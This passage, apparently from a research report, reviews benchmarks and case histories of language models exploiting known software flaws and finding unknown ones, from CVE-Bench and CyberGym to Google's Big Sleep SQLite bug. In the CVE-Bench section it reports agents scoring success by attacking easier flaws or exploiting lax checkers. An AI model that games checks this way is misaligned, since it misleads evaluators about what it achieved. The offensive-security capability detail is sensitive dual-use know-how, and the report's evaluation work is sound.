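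AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, did better without descriptions of the vulnerabilities than with them. Zhu and colleagues found from its logs that it sometimes attacked an easier flaw in the same program, typically in the login form. A success in CVE-Bench therefore shows that an agent got into the application, but not necessarily that it exploited the listed CVE.

CVE-Bench does not independently confirm the April result, because Fang was one of its co-authors. It has been useful mainly because others could examine it, unlike the April agent. An audit in July 2025 found that its scoring was too generous. The check for one type of SQL injection looked for a particular command in the database's log, where the command could appear without having run. The auditors estimated that this overstated performance by 32.5%. In another task, the agent was supposed to make the target contact an outside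 server, but it could pass by contacting that server directly. *CyberEvolver* reported another fault, in the WordPress tasks. The checker could record the site's starting state before WordPress had finished installing, then count WordPress's own updates as a successful attack. Later versions of CVE-Bench corrected the first two faults, and *CyberEvolver* contains a fix for the third.

These faults matter for the most striking result reported. *CyberEvolver* records that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, gives a 90% success rate without descriptions or source code. But OpenAI used version 1.0 of the benchmark, which still had the faulty checks, and only 34 of the 40 tasks. The flaws were also well over a year old by then, so the model may have seen write-ups of them in training. Two research systems, PenForge and AXE, reached 30% within five attempts in early 2026.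 *AXE* (2026) applies essentially Rohlf's criticism to PenForge: its model was trained on data from after the flaws were disclosed, its agent could use the internet while attacking, and its makers did not release full records of the runs.

Two studies from autumn 2025 come closer to settling the original dispute. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 100 web flaws. From the description alone, they produced a valid proof of concept, meaning an input that demonstrates the flaw, for 8%. When the researchers added the relevant functions from the source code, DeepSeek-R1 reached 54% and GPT-4o 38%. In *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025), a pipeline of language models first gathered more material about each flaw from several sources, then reproduced 71 of 102 CVEs from 2020 to 2025. The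 results differ because the models had different amounts of information. A description alone is seldom enough, as Rohlf found with his one example, but models do well with more. The second study is the best outside confirmation of the weak form because its researchers released their code and exploits, though many of its flaws were old enough to have been in the models' training data.

### CyberGym

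In June 2025, Wang, Shi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published *CyberGym*, which tests AI agents on 1,507 flaws from 188 widely used open-source projects. All are memory-safety bugs that OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, had found and maintainers had fixed. In the main task, the agent gets a short description and the full source code from before the fix, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Human experts need about five hours to do this from a public report.

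Wang and colleagues run the agent's input on two versions of the program, both built to stop with an error report when they misuse memory. The input must crash the old version but not the repaired one, which shows that the agent hit the intended flaw. The task has several levels of difficulty. In the easiest, the agent also gets the fix. Wang and colleagues regard this as the realistic one-day case, because attackers routinely study patches to learn what was wrong.

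Claude Sonnet 4 did best among models without extended reasoning, at 17.9%. GPT-5 rose from 7.7% to 22.0% with extended reasoning. That result comes from a revision of the June paper, since OpenAI released GPT-5 only in August 2025. Most of the tasks that agents solved needed few steps and short inputs. Wang and colleagues checked whether models did better on flaws old enough to be in their training data and saw no strong effect.

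CyberGym added larger, independent evidence, but it tests less than the Illinois papers do, because a model only has to cause a crash. A high score shows that a model can understand a bug report and find the bug, but not that it can write an exploit.

Developers nevertheless adopted the benchmark quickly. Wang and colleagues note that the system cards for Anthropic's Claude models use it, as do those for Kimi and GLM, two families of Chinese models. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a September report on training models for cyber work, ranks models on all 1,507 tasks, but the scores may not be directly comparable, because those for closed models come from their developers, while the open models ran in one common set-up. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), adds the writing of patches, so it covers the full process from discovering a flaw to repairing it.

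### From patch to exploit in hours

The danger of a published flaw depends on whether attackers can use it before users install the fix, so speed matters as much as success. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues published Anthropic's measurements in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* on 8 June 2026. ("N-day" is another name for one-day.) They note that the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used, and that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of the 25 published flaws in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant.

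Their first test used 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model worked in a sealed environment with no internet access. It received the public code change, minus any test the maintainers had added to demonstrate the bug, along with the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating and runnable versions from before and after the fix, but not the advisory. An exploit counted only if it read a random secret from a file that JavaScript cannot reach, and only on the unrepaired version.

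Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, triggered 14 of the 18 flaws and wrote working exploits for eight. It finished the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two exploits, and two older models wrote one each. Firefox fixes took a median of 19 days to reach users after appearing in the public code.

The second test was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish Windows' source code. Xiao and colleagues gave the models 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, all newer than the models' training data. For each flaw, the models received the program before and after the fix, an automatic reconstruction of its code and Microsoft's public advisory. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the flaws and used eight to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account. The eight takeovers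 cost $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each. No other model gained full control through any of the flaws. Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those.

These results meet the condition Rohlf set in 2024, since the model could not look anything up. They also go beyond it, because the targets were complex programs that take several steps to exploit. However, the model worked from a patch, which gives an attacker more information than a CVE description.

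The speeds are best cases, because Xiao and colleagues count the fastest of three trials for each flaw. They tested the JavaScript component outside the full browser, which would put further barriers in an attacker's way. The fixes they used had been public for at least 90 days, so the one-hour figure is a reconstruction of how fast an attacker could have exploited a newly released fix. They conclude that one person without special expertise can convert a month of patches "in a single afternoon", which goes further than their results. Those were 12 hours for eight of 18 Firefox flaws, in a test that Anthropic's security researchers had set up. Nobody outside the company has published a repeat of the experiment. The checks were strict, though, so the finding that a patch can yield an exploit within a day still seems hard to dispute.

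The success rates in this field differ mainly because the tasks do:

| Test | What the model received | What counted as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois group, April 2024 | Description, web search | Working attack | 13 of 15 |
| Fang and colleagues, June 2024 | No description | Working attack | 8 of 15 |
| Zhu and colleagues, March 2025 | Description | One of eight kinds of damage | 13% or 25% of 40 |
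| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Description, source code | Crash | 22.0% of 1,507 |
| Xiao and colleagues, June 2026, Firefox | Code change, no internet | Control of the program | 8 of 18 |
| Xiao and colleagues, June 2026, Windows | Old and new program, advisory, no internet | Control of the machine | 8 of 21 |

### Who else could claim April 2024

No security firm or AI developer seems to have published such a demonstration earlier. Among developers, OpenAI came nearest with its GPT-4 system card of March 2023, which reported no complete attack. Google DeepMind's tests of March 2024, which the Illinois group cites as the closest contemporary work, used hacking exercises. Rohlf had every reason to mention an earlier case if he knew of one, but he pointed instead to the many existing tools that automate parts of an attack without a language model.

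Safety-motivated groups took about a year to contribute. The US AI Safety Institute joined the academics who had established the milestone in confirming it, by helping to develop CVE-Bench, which appeared 11 months after the April paper. Open Philanthropy paid for part of the benchmark. OpenAI's CVE-Bench score came 22 months after the April paper, and Anthropic's study of Firefox and Windows patches came 26 months after it.

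## Unknown bugs found with language models before November 2024

Nearly all the flaws in the tests above already had public descriptions. The next milestone is a language model helping to find a bug that the maintainers of real software did not know about.

The claims differ in how large a part the model played. In model-assisted fuzzing, a model writes test material and a fuzzer uses it to make the software fail. In code reading, a model reads the source code and points to the fault. Academics reached the milestone through fuzzing at the end of December 2022, more than half a year before Happe and Cito's script gained root on a practice machine. The earliest known claim for code reading is from Alfredo Ortega, a security researcher, in the first half of 2024. All the finds below came before 1 November 2024, when Google announced the SQLite bug its Big Sleep agent had found, although Google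 explained one of them only after that date.

### Where the model fits into fuzzing

To fuzz a program, a person first writes a fuzz target, a short piece of code that passes an input to one part of the program. The fuzzer then generates inputs and keeps altering the ones that reach new code. A detector built into the test copy of the program stops the run as soon as the program misuses memory. Somebody then works out the cause of the crash.

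Much of the skill in fuzzing is in the preparation. Most software rejects random bytes that do not resemble a valid file, network message or command, so a fuzzer gets past the first checks only if someone has described what a plausible input looks like. Language models are good at writing these descriptions because their training data contains so much code and documentation.

Model-assisted fuzzing requires the model to understand less about a bug than code reading does. In an invented example, a photo viewer reserves room for a 64-character caption, then copies in whatever caption the file contains without checking its length. In model-assisted fuzzing, the model finds the function that loads captions and writes twenty lines of code that call it. It doesn't need to identify the bug, because the fuzzer supplies captions until one is too long and the detector reports an overflow. In code reading,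 the model has to work out from the function itself that the length is never checked and that a longer caption will overwrite adjacent memory. It may then write a photo file that demonstrates the bug.

A fuzzer that finds nothing may never have reached the faulty code, but its crashes are easy to check, since anyone can rerun the input. A model that reads code can describe a convincing flaw that does not exist, so its reports need checking by a person or a test. However, it can also notice faults that never cause a crash, such as a website that lets one customer delete another's files. Code reading is closer to what a human bug hunter does, and a bug found that way is better evidence of the model's own hacking ability. A bug found by fuzzing shows that the model wrote useful test code, but the discovery also depended on the fuzzer.

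### University fuzzers

A team at the University of Illinois (not Fang's) posted the TitanFuzz preprint on 30 December 2022. TitanFuzz tested TensorFlow and PyTorch, two popular libraries for building neural networks. A fuzzer for such a library has to produce short, valid Python programs that call the library in sensible ways. TitanFuzz asked OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on code, to write programs that used a given library function. It then blanked out parts of those programs and had Meta's InCoder, a model that can fill gaps, complete them differently. It repeated this cycle many times, favouring programs that chained together many different library calls. Each program ran on an ordinary processor and on a graphics chip, and a crash or a difference between the two results suggested a bug.

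TitanFuzz reported 65 bugs, and the libraries' developers confirmed more than 40 of them as previously unknown. These were not necessarily security flaws, since a wrong numerical answer can ruin an experiment without helping an intruder. TitanFuzz therefore met the milestone in its loosest form, which is finding an unknown bug of any kind.

A year later, on 31 December 2023, researchers from the same university posted KernelGPT, a method for finding bugs in the Linux kernel. Google's kernel fuzzer, Syzkaller, needs a written specification of each command that a device driver accepts, including the structure of its arguments. People had written these specifications by hand, and many drivers had none. KernelGPT gave GPT-4 a driver's source code and prompted it to work out the commands. If GPT-4 requested a function that it had not seen, it received the code in the next round. Syzkaller's tools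 then checked the specification, and GPT-4 used any error messages to repair it.

In KernelGPT, GPT-4 read the source code of kernel drivers to work out how other programs should call them, and the fuzzer Syzkaller then found the bugs. The first version of the paper, from 2023, reported several previously unknown bugs. A later version, published after 2023, counts 24, of which 11 have CVE numbers.

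A team led from the National University of Singapore presented ChatAFL, a tool for testing network servers, at the NDSS security conference in February 2024. Servers that stream video or transfer files expect messages in a fixed format and a sensible order, and the rules are in long public documents that a model has probably seen in training. ChatAFL used GPT-3.5 to write down the format of each message type and add missing messages to the fuzzer's starting examples. When the fuzzer stopped reaching new code, the model also suggested a message that might move the server into a new state.

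ChatAFL, a fuzzer that uses GPT-3.5, found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. Its developers also ran two older fuzzers without a language model, AFLNet and NSFuzz, which found three and four of the nine. This comparison is the clearest measure of a model's contribution in the early fuzzing work, and it suggests that GPT-3.5 roughly doubled the yield of an already effective method. Because the older fuzzers found some of the same bugs, an unknown bug found with a model's help did not necessarily require the model.

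### OSS-Fuzz and the OpenSSL flaw

Google (2024) described in a blog post on 20 November 2024 how OSS-Fuzz, the service that supplied the flaws in CyberGym, began using a language model. The team had announced in August 2023 that it would use a model to write fuzz targets, which people had previously written for each project.

In the post, Google divides the job into five steps:

1. drafting a fuzz target;
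2. fixing the errors that stop it compiling;
3. running it briefly and correcting obvious mistakes;
4. running it for longer and sorting the crashes by cause;
5. repairing the vulnerabilities.

In August 2023 the model handled the first two steps. Google gave it a simple prompt with a few fixed examples, then the compiler's error messages until the target worked. Google released the framework to the public in January 2024, when it was producing useful targets for 160 projects, though for many others the model could not produce a single working target. That month Google also reported the first two new vulnerabilities, in cJSON, a library that reads JSON data, and libplist, which handles Apple's settings files.

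By November 2024 the model could carry out the first four steps. Google attributes the improvement partly to giving the model the definitions of the functions and data types it had to use, the places in the project that used them, and existing tests, which made it less likely to invent details. The model also worked in a loop like a human developer, writing a target, running it, correcting it and examining the crashes. The number of C and C++ projects with improved coverage rose to 272, and the new targets covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code. In one project coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

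These targets led to 26 new vulnerabilities. That is few compared with the more than 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz had found in eight years, but the software had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of the new bugs was in a cJSON function that already had a human-written fuzz target. According to Google, a fuzzer can reach a line of code without exposing its bugs, because the line may fail only under particular settings or after particular earlier steps.

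The most prominent of the 26 was CVE-2024-9143, in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet. The bug can make a program read or write outside the memory set aside for certain cryptographic calculations. OpenSSL's maintainers rated its severity as low because programs rarely let an outsider supply the unusual values that trigger it. Google believes that the flaw was about two decades old and that the existing human-written targets could not have found it, though a person could presumably have written one that did.

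In its post, Google says the flaw was "discovered by LLMs", which gives the model too much credit. The model wrote the fuzz target, the code that let the fuzzer reach the flaw, and by late 2024 it also helped sort the resulting crashes. But the fuzzer produced the input that exposed the flaw. Google accurately says in the same post that each of the 26 flaws came from AI-written or AI-improved fuzz targets.

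Google reported the flaw to OpenSSL on 16 September 2024 and OpenSSL published a fix on 16 October, both before the Big Sleep announcement, but Google did not explain how it had found the flaw until 20 November. OpenSSL's October advisory credited Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen framework, so an informed reader could have guessed that a model was involved. Outsiders could not examine how much the model did from that credit alone, so the priority date for Google's claim to have found the flaw with a model is 20 November. Google's earlier claim to have found unknown flaws this way rests on the January 2024 bugs in cJSON and libplist, which confirmed what the university fuzzers had shown.

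### Ortega's overflow in OpenBSD

On 17 August 2024, Ortega (2024) wrote to oss-security, a public mailing list about security flaws in open-source software, that he had found "a real bug" with Mistral-Medium, a model from the French company Mistral. The bug was in the kernel of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for checking their own code for security problems. The kernel keeps a table for relaying IPv6 traffic addressed to many recipients at once. According to Ortega, a program that requested the table's contents could make the kernel write past the end of an allocated block of memory, a memory-safety bug called a heap overflow. He did not claim in the message to have an exploit.

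Ortega used his own open-source tool, which he described as simple. It passes source code to a language model and asks for vulnerabilities. He did not use a fuzzer, so if his account is right, this is the earliest candidate for a model finding an unknown flaw by reading code. He did not say in his message how many of the tool's reports were false or how long he spent checking them. He also knew the system unusually well. In 2007, while working at Core Security, he found a flaw in OpenBSD's IPv6 code that let a remote attacker corrupt kernel memory. Even if the model pointed to the new flaw, he was well placed to find it himself, because he would have known which part of the system to examine and could have recognised a correct report among many false ones.

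Ortega gave conflicting dates for the discovery. In August he wrote that he had found the bug "almost 6 months ago", which means late February or early March 2024. But a news report on the Big Sleep announcement, reposted by the forum member oldschool as *Google Researchers Claim First Vulnerability Found Using AI*, quotes a post on X in which Ortega dated the discovery to April and the publication to June. He may have been counting from different events, such as the day the model flagged the code and the day he was sure of the bug, but neither text explains the gap.

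OpenBSD's published change lists do not show when Ortega found the overflow. Version 7.5 was released in April 2024 and version 7.6 in October. The list of changes between them includes several small repairs to sysctl, the interface through which programs query the kernel, but no entry that clearly matches Ortega's overflow. That would fit a fix made before version 7.5 was complete, and so a discovery in February. This is weak evidence, however, because the list is only a selection of important and visible changes, and the complete record is on the developers' mailing list. A dated commit there would be much better evidence than either of Ortega's recollections.

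Ortega's August message links to a write-up and a tool that were already online, so he had published by 17 August at the latest. June is plausible, but that date depends on his own statement in a reposted news report. The event date is therefore between late February and April 2024, and the priority date is between June and 17 August.

OpenBSD remains a popular target for people looking for old bugs. When Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it highlighted the model's discovery of a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD's network code, according to APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026).

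### Team Atlanta's SQLite bug

The AI Cyber Challenge was a competition to build tools that find and repair flaws without human help. DARPA ran it with ARPA-H, the US agency for health research, as a successor to the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. This time the targets were real software, which Wheeler (2024), in *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*, lists as the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite, the automation server Jenkins and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. The organisers planted the same artificial flaws in each target for every team. Seven teams won $2 million each and a place in the 2025 final.

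David Wheeler works for the Open Source Security Foundation, which was helping DARPA with the competition, so he had an interest in its success. Even so, two days after Ortega's message, he wrote that the tools had found and fixed many of the planted flaws in Nginx and a few in most of the other projects, but had struggled with the much larger Linux kernel.

Team Atlanta, a group of university and industry researchers led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, also found a flaw that nobody had planted, as the runner-up had in 2016. Its system, Atlantis, found the flaw in SQLite, which the team had not known would be among the targets. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* traces the bug to SQLite's text-search module. Each option for setting up a search table should come with a value. If the value was missing, the code still looked for it,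 one place beyond the end of the option list. The memory there held a zero, which the program treated as the value's address, causing a crash.

SQLite's maintainers committed a fix on 6 August 2024, a few days before the organisers announced the results at DEF CON. Team Atlanta had made its find public by 16 August, when Wheeler linked to its announcement. Going by firmly dated documents alone, Team Atlanta was a day ahead of Ortega, but if Ortega published in June, he was first by about two months.

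It is hard to tell how much the language model contributed to the discovery. Atlantis combined language-model agents with static analysis, which examines code without running it, and dynamic analysis, such as fuzzing, which runs the program and observes what happens. The team had also written its members' code-review habits into structured prompts, so the system contained a good deal of human expertise. Team Atlanta calls the system "LLM-based" but does not say which component first noticed this bug or wrote the input that triggered it.

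The bug itself hints slightly that the model helped to find it. To trigger the bug, an input must end right after the exact name of a valid option. A model that had read the code could easily write such an input, whereas a fuzzer that altered text at random would seldom produce one. But people often give fuzzers a dictionary of the words that a program recognises, and a fuzzer with such a dictionary could also have found the bug. It is fairest to credit the whole system and leave open how much each part contributed.

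The model's part in repairing the bug is much clearer. Language-model agents in Atlantis wrote, tested and refined a patch in about 15 minutes. In a simpler experiment, the team gave two models the crash report, the triggering inputs and the faulty function, and asked each for a repair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's patch stopped the crash but left the program reading past the end of its list. GPT-4o's patch checked for the end of the list, but for only one of the two affected options. Atlantis's patch made the check before the program read anything, which protected both. These results show that the models could understand the bug once somebody had found it, which is a smaller achievement than finding it.

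The SQLite bug did not help Team Atlanta earn the $2 million, although the opening of the team's account can give that impression. According to a footnote in the account, previously unknown bugs did not count, and the team qualified with planted bugs. The SQLite bug is stronger evidence than the planted ones because nobody had designed it for a machine to find.

This crash, called a null-pointer dereference, is less serious than the heap overflow that Ortega reported. A pointer holds the address of a piece of data, and a null pointer holds zero. Modern operating systems block access to the memory around address zero, so an ordinary program that follows a null pointer stops immediately. An attacker who causes this can shut the program down but cannot choose what it reads or writes next. In a heap overflow, the program writes data into memory that belongs to something else. An attacker who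 controls that data may be able to take control of the program with careful preparation.

Team Atlanta's bug was even less exploitable than most of its type. SQLite had reserved more memory than the list needed, so the stray read stayed within SQLite's own space. SQLite also fills new memory with zeros, so an attacker could not plant a useful address there. The team acknowledged that human researchers might find the bug trivial, but it was previously unknown, in one of the most widely used programs in the world, and found without human help during the competition. It meets the milestone as worded above, but would not if the milestone required an exploitable bug.

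### Security firms in October 2024

Two security firms then published many finds within about ten days of each other. Both relied mainly on models that read code and concentrated on applications and web services, where most flaws do not involve memory.

Protect AI, which sold security products for machine-learning systems, released Vulnhuntr in the second half of October 2024. This open-source tool searches Python programs for vulnerabilities. It starts with the files that handle data from outside and uses a model, normally Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to look for possible flaws in them. When the analysis requires another function, a conventional code-analysis program fetches it. This continues until the model has traced the data from where an outsider can enter it to where it could do harm. The tool then produces a report with a sample attack and a confidence score. People ran the tool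 and had to judge which of its reports were correct.

Protect AI said that Vulnhuntr had found more than a dozen unknown flaws in popular Python projects, including one that let an attacker run commands on servers using RAGFlow, a tool for questioning documents with a language model. The firm announced these as the first zero-days that an autonomous AI had found in real software. Ortega had already published his write-up, so that claim is wrong unless "autonomous" excludes his tool. There seems little reason to exclude it, since both tools passed code to a model and left the checking to a person. Vulnhuntr is better credited with showing that the method worked repeatedly, across many projects, with code that anyone could run.

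ZeroPath, a start-up that sells code scanning, published its results on 29 October 2024. *Autonomous Discovery of Critical Zero-Days* (Karger, 2024) lists 19 flaws dated from 21 July to 24 October. The firm's first find precedes Team Atlanta's bug by about two weeks by event date, but follows it by more than two months by priority date. The July date rests on the firm's own list. Three of the flaws had CVE numbers, and the other 16 were still awaiting them.

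Some of the flaws were in open-source tools released by Netflix, Hulu and Salesforce, not in the companies' customer services. Eight of the 19 were in RAGFlow, where Vulnhuntr had already found a flaw. Ten were authorisation failures, in which the program did not check whether users were allowed to do what they asked. One of them let a user delete other people's conversations. The earlier fuzzing work could not have found this type of bug, because the program does what its code instructs and no detector reports a fault. Five more involved careless handling of files, and three let an attacker run code.

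Karger does not name the model but describes the method. Language-model agents first identify the applications in a code repository. Conventional software then maps which functions call which others, and the tool marks the points that outsiders can reach and the checks that protect them. It looks for flaws using a large set of fixed rules and its own attack scenarios. Other agents then debate whether each suspected attack would work, and a language model estimates its likelihood and severity.

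In this last check, one model judges another's reasoning. ZeroPath describes its product as a static tool, so this process does not run the software to see whether the attack succeeds. The dated list is therefore weaker evidence than a set of reproducible crashes would be, and the strongest evidence comes from the flaws with CVE numbers. The title of ZeroPath's account calls the discovery autonomous, but the account does not make clear how much the company's staff did to select and confirm the findings before reporting them.

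Karger writes that most of the bugs were simple and that a researcher reviewing the code, or in some cases a conventional scanner, could have found them. He argues that the model's main contribution is to discard false alarms, such as a warning about test code or about a command that only an administrator can use. This claim is more modest than the title's "critical zero-days" but more useful, because a scanner that raises too many false alarms is of little use on thousands of projects. Karger dates the first practical demonstrations to researchers in the AI Cyber Challenge in early 2023, but DARPA did not announce that competition until August 2023.

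Ortega published before either firm, so neither was the first to show that language models can find unknown bugs by reading code. Together, though, the firms confirmed it on new targets and for new types of flaw. No safety-motivated group published a comparable find in this period. The table lists the candidates by public date, using the June date Ortega gave for his own work.

| Public from | Found or reported | Software and bug | Model's part | People's part | Evidence |
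|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2022 | 2022 | TensorFlow and PyTorch: crashes and wrong results (TitanFuzz) | Codex and InCoder wrote test programs | Built the fuzzer, reported the bugs | Developers confirmed more than 40 as new |
| 31 December 2023 | 2023 | Linux kernel: several bugs (KernelGPT) | GPT-4 wrote specifications for a fuzzer | Built the system, reported the bugs | Later version counts 24 bugs, 11 with CVE numbers |
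| January 2024 | By January 2024 | cJSON and libplist: one vulnerability each (OSS-Fuzz) | Unnamed model wrote fuzz targets | Built the framework, handled the crashes | Google's own report |
| February 2024 | By February 2024 | Network servers: nine vulnerabilities (ChatAFL) | GPT-3.5 described and suggested messages | Built the fuzzer, examined the crashes | Comparison with two older fuzzers |
| June 2024 by Ortega's account, 17 August at the latest | Late February to April 2024 | OpenBSD kernel: heap overflow | Mistral-Medium read source code | An expert chose the target and judged the output | Write-up and open-source tool |
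| By 16 August 2024 | By 6 August 2024 | SQLite: null-pointer dereference (Team Atlanta) | Unnamed models worked with program analysis, shares unknown | Built the system, no help during the run | SQLite's fix of 6 August |
| Second half of October 2024 | 2024 | Python projects: more than a dozen flaws (Vulnhuntr) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet read source code | Chose the projects, checked the reports | Open-source tool, published flaws |
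| 29 October 2024 | From 21 July 2024 | Applications and web services: 19 flaws, mostly missing permission checks (ZeroPath) | Unnamed models read code and judged suspected attacks | Not fully described | Dated list, three CVE numbers |
| 20 November 2024 | 16 September 2024 | OpenSSL: out-of-bounds memory access (OSS-Fuzz) | Unnamed model wrote the fuzz target | Built the framework, reported the flaw | CVE-2024-9143, fix of 16 October |

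## Google's Big Sleep and the SQLite bug

On 1 November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, a language-model agent, had found a serious memory-safety bug in the database SQLite, and claimed this was a first. Google published enough about the bug for outsiders to check it. The claim to be first is more doubtful, because it depends on several qualifiers and Ortega's OpenBSD overflow meets most of them.

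### Project Naptime

Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, which Google's Project Zero team started in mid-2023. Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand described the project in a post that Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* dates to 20 June 2024. They were responding to results from CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that Meta had released earlier that year. Some of the tests give a model the source code of a small, computer-generated program with a memory bug. The model has to write an input that crashes the program or makes it print a score it could never print in normal use. Meta's researchers found that no model did well and concluded that models were not yet likely to disrupt attack or defence.

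Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought that Meta's rules made the tasks unrealistically hard. The model had to reply immediately with only the input, so it could neither reason in writing nor try anything out. Naptime lets it do both. The agent can look up functions in the code, run Python scripts to build precise inputs and watch the program in a debugger. When it reports success, a separate program checks whether the target crashed. Each attempt can take up to 16 steps, and Naptime makes up to 20 independent attempts because Glazunov and Brand found that a model seldom explored several ideas well in a single attempt.

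On the simpler tasks, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1 in Meta's paper, 0.71 with a single Naptime attempt and 1.00 with ten. On the harder tasks, which require a crash, the headline rise from 0.24 to 0.76 overstates the gain, because many of the programs contained an accidental shortcut that made them easy to crash. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo with Naptime scored 0.55 with 20 attempts and 0.32 with one. Using the same crash detector, Meta's prompt scored 0.26, and only 0.32 with 20 attempts, so Naptime's tools helped mainly in combination with repeated attempts.

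Glazunov and Brand thought the tools needed substantial progress before they could affect a security researcher's daily work. An exercise always contains a bug, and the attacker always knows how to feed data to the program, whereas in real software much of the work is deciding where to look.

### From a code change to a crash

Naptime became Big Sleep when Google DeepMind joined the project. Google's team chose SQLite for the agent's first extensive test on real software because Team Atlanta's system had found a null-pointer dereference there in August. The team wanted to see whether its own agent could find something more serious. Georgia Tech quoted Hanqing Zhao, a PhD student on Team Atlanta, as being "thrilled" that Team Atlanta's work had inspired Google.

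The team asked the agent to do variant analysis, which means starting from a flaw that has already been fixed and looking for similar ones, rather than to search the whole of SQLite. According to Google Project Zero, attackers keep finding such variants by hand, and the task suits language models because it gives them a definite idea to test. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. It then gave the agent a change and the developers' note on its purpose, and asked it to check the current code for related problems that remained.

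In the successful run, the agent used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and was given a large code change only loosely connected with the bug it eventually found. The agent guessed that SQLite might mishandle certain search conditions, and adapted one of the developers' tests to check. The test failed because it needed a component that was missing from the agent's copy of SQLite. The agent substituted a feature that produces a table of numbers, and a few steps later it had a query that crashed the program. Its idea of the bug had been vague until the crash, but it then explained the cause correctly in a summary that the team considered almost ready to send to SQLite's developers.

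The bug comes from how SQLite numbers a table's columns. It counts from zero and uses −1 for the row's own identifier. When someone searches the table of numbers, SQLite notes which conditions the search contains in a list with seven places, and it finds the right place by subtracting one from the column number. For a search by row identifier, that gives −2, so SQLite writes to memory two places before the list begins. Programmers call this a stack buffer underflow because the list is on the stack, the area of memory where a running function keeps its working data. In Google's tests, the stray write damaged the address SQLite was about to follow to the next condition.

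SQLite's developers had unknowingly helped the agent by placing a check at this point in the code. The team gave the agent a copy with such checks switched on, so the program stopped with a message naming the faulty line. The copies that ordinary users run don't include these checks, so the program would carry on with the damaged address.

Google found and reported the bug in early October 2024. The developers fixed it the same day, before it appeared in an official release. Google did not publish how many code changes the agent examined, or how often it failed or raised a false alarm. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether its success rate was closer to one in ten runs or one in ten thousand.

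### Why the fuzzers had missed it

SQLite is among the most heavily tested programs in the world, and a short query was enough to trigger this bug. Fuzzers had missed it mainly because hardly anyone was fuzzing the faulty code. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tested a version of SQLite without the table-of-numbers feature. Another fuzzing set-up included an older copy of the function, which did not have the bug. A third tested the right program but, as far as the Big Sleep team could tell, few people used it. The bug must also have been fairly new, since it was not in the older copy, so fuzzers had had less time to find it than they'd had with OpenSSL's two-decade-old flaw.

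The team then tried to find the bug with AFL, a well-known fuzzer, using the same program that the agent had attacked and starting examples that contained the necessary keywords. After 150 CPU-hours, AFL had not found the bug. Adding the keywords to its dictionary did not help much either. AFL could find the bug quickly only if one of the starting examples was already very close to the query that caused the crash. Reaching the faulty code was not enough, because only one unusual value made it fail.

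This comparison is suggestive but not strong. As the team admitted, AFL is poorly suited to a text language such as SQL, because most of its random changes produce queries that SQLite rejects immediately. The team also did not say how much computing the agent had used, so nobody can compare the two methods on that measure. It was more cautious than most of the press coverage, judging that, for now, a fuzzer written for the particular target would probably be "at least as effective" at finding vulnerabilities.

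### Google's claim, qualifier by qualifier

The Big Sleep team wrote that it believed this was "the first public example of an AI agent finding" a previously unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used real software. Everyone accepts that the bug was previously unknown.

The word *public* excludes an earlier find by Google's own OSS-Fuzz team, which had reported the OpenSSL flaw a few weeks before Big Sleep's find but did not explain the model's role until after Big Sleep's announcement. OpenSSL therefore comes first by event date, and Big Sleep by priority date. The exclusion is fair, but at least one outsider had already noticed the credit in the October advisory, since Ortega cited the OpenSSL work in an article of 4 November, more than two weeks before Google's explanation.

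The term *AI agent* excludes the model-assisted fuzzing of TitanFuzz, KernelGPT, ChatAFL and the early OSS-Fuzz work. The distinction is fair, since Big Sleep's agent formed an idea, tested it, recovered from an error and produced the crash itself. It is also the best argument against Ortega. If the tool Ortega described only questioned a model about source code, it was not an agent, because the model neither ran anything nor chose its next step. However, whether the model had a debugger matters little for dating when a language model first recognised an unknown memory bug in real code.

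Google's requirement that the bug be *exploitable* also fairly excludes Team Atlanta's SQLite crash, which Google openly acknowledged. But Google did not prove that its own bug met the requirement. It published no exploit and wrote only that the damaged address was "likely" to be exploitable, adding that the effect depended on how the program was compiled. The published code also shows that the stray write stores the condition's position in the search, a small whole number, so an attacker would have limited control over the value written. ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reported that the researchers considered exploitation difficult, but they had applied the word non-trivial to working out how to trigger the bug. Ortega did not claim an exploit either, but if a plausible route to control is enough for Google's bug to count as exploitable, it should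 be enough for his heap overflow.

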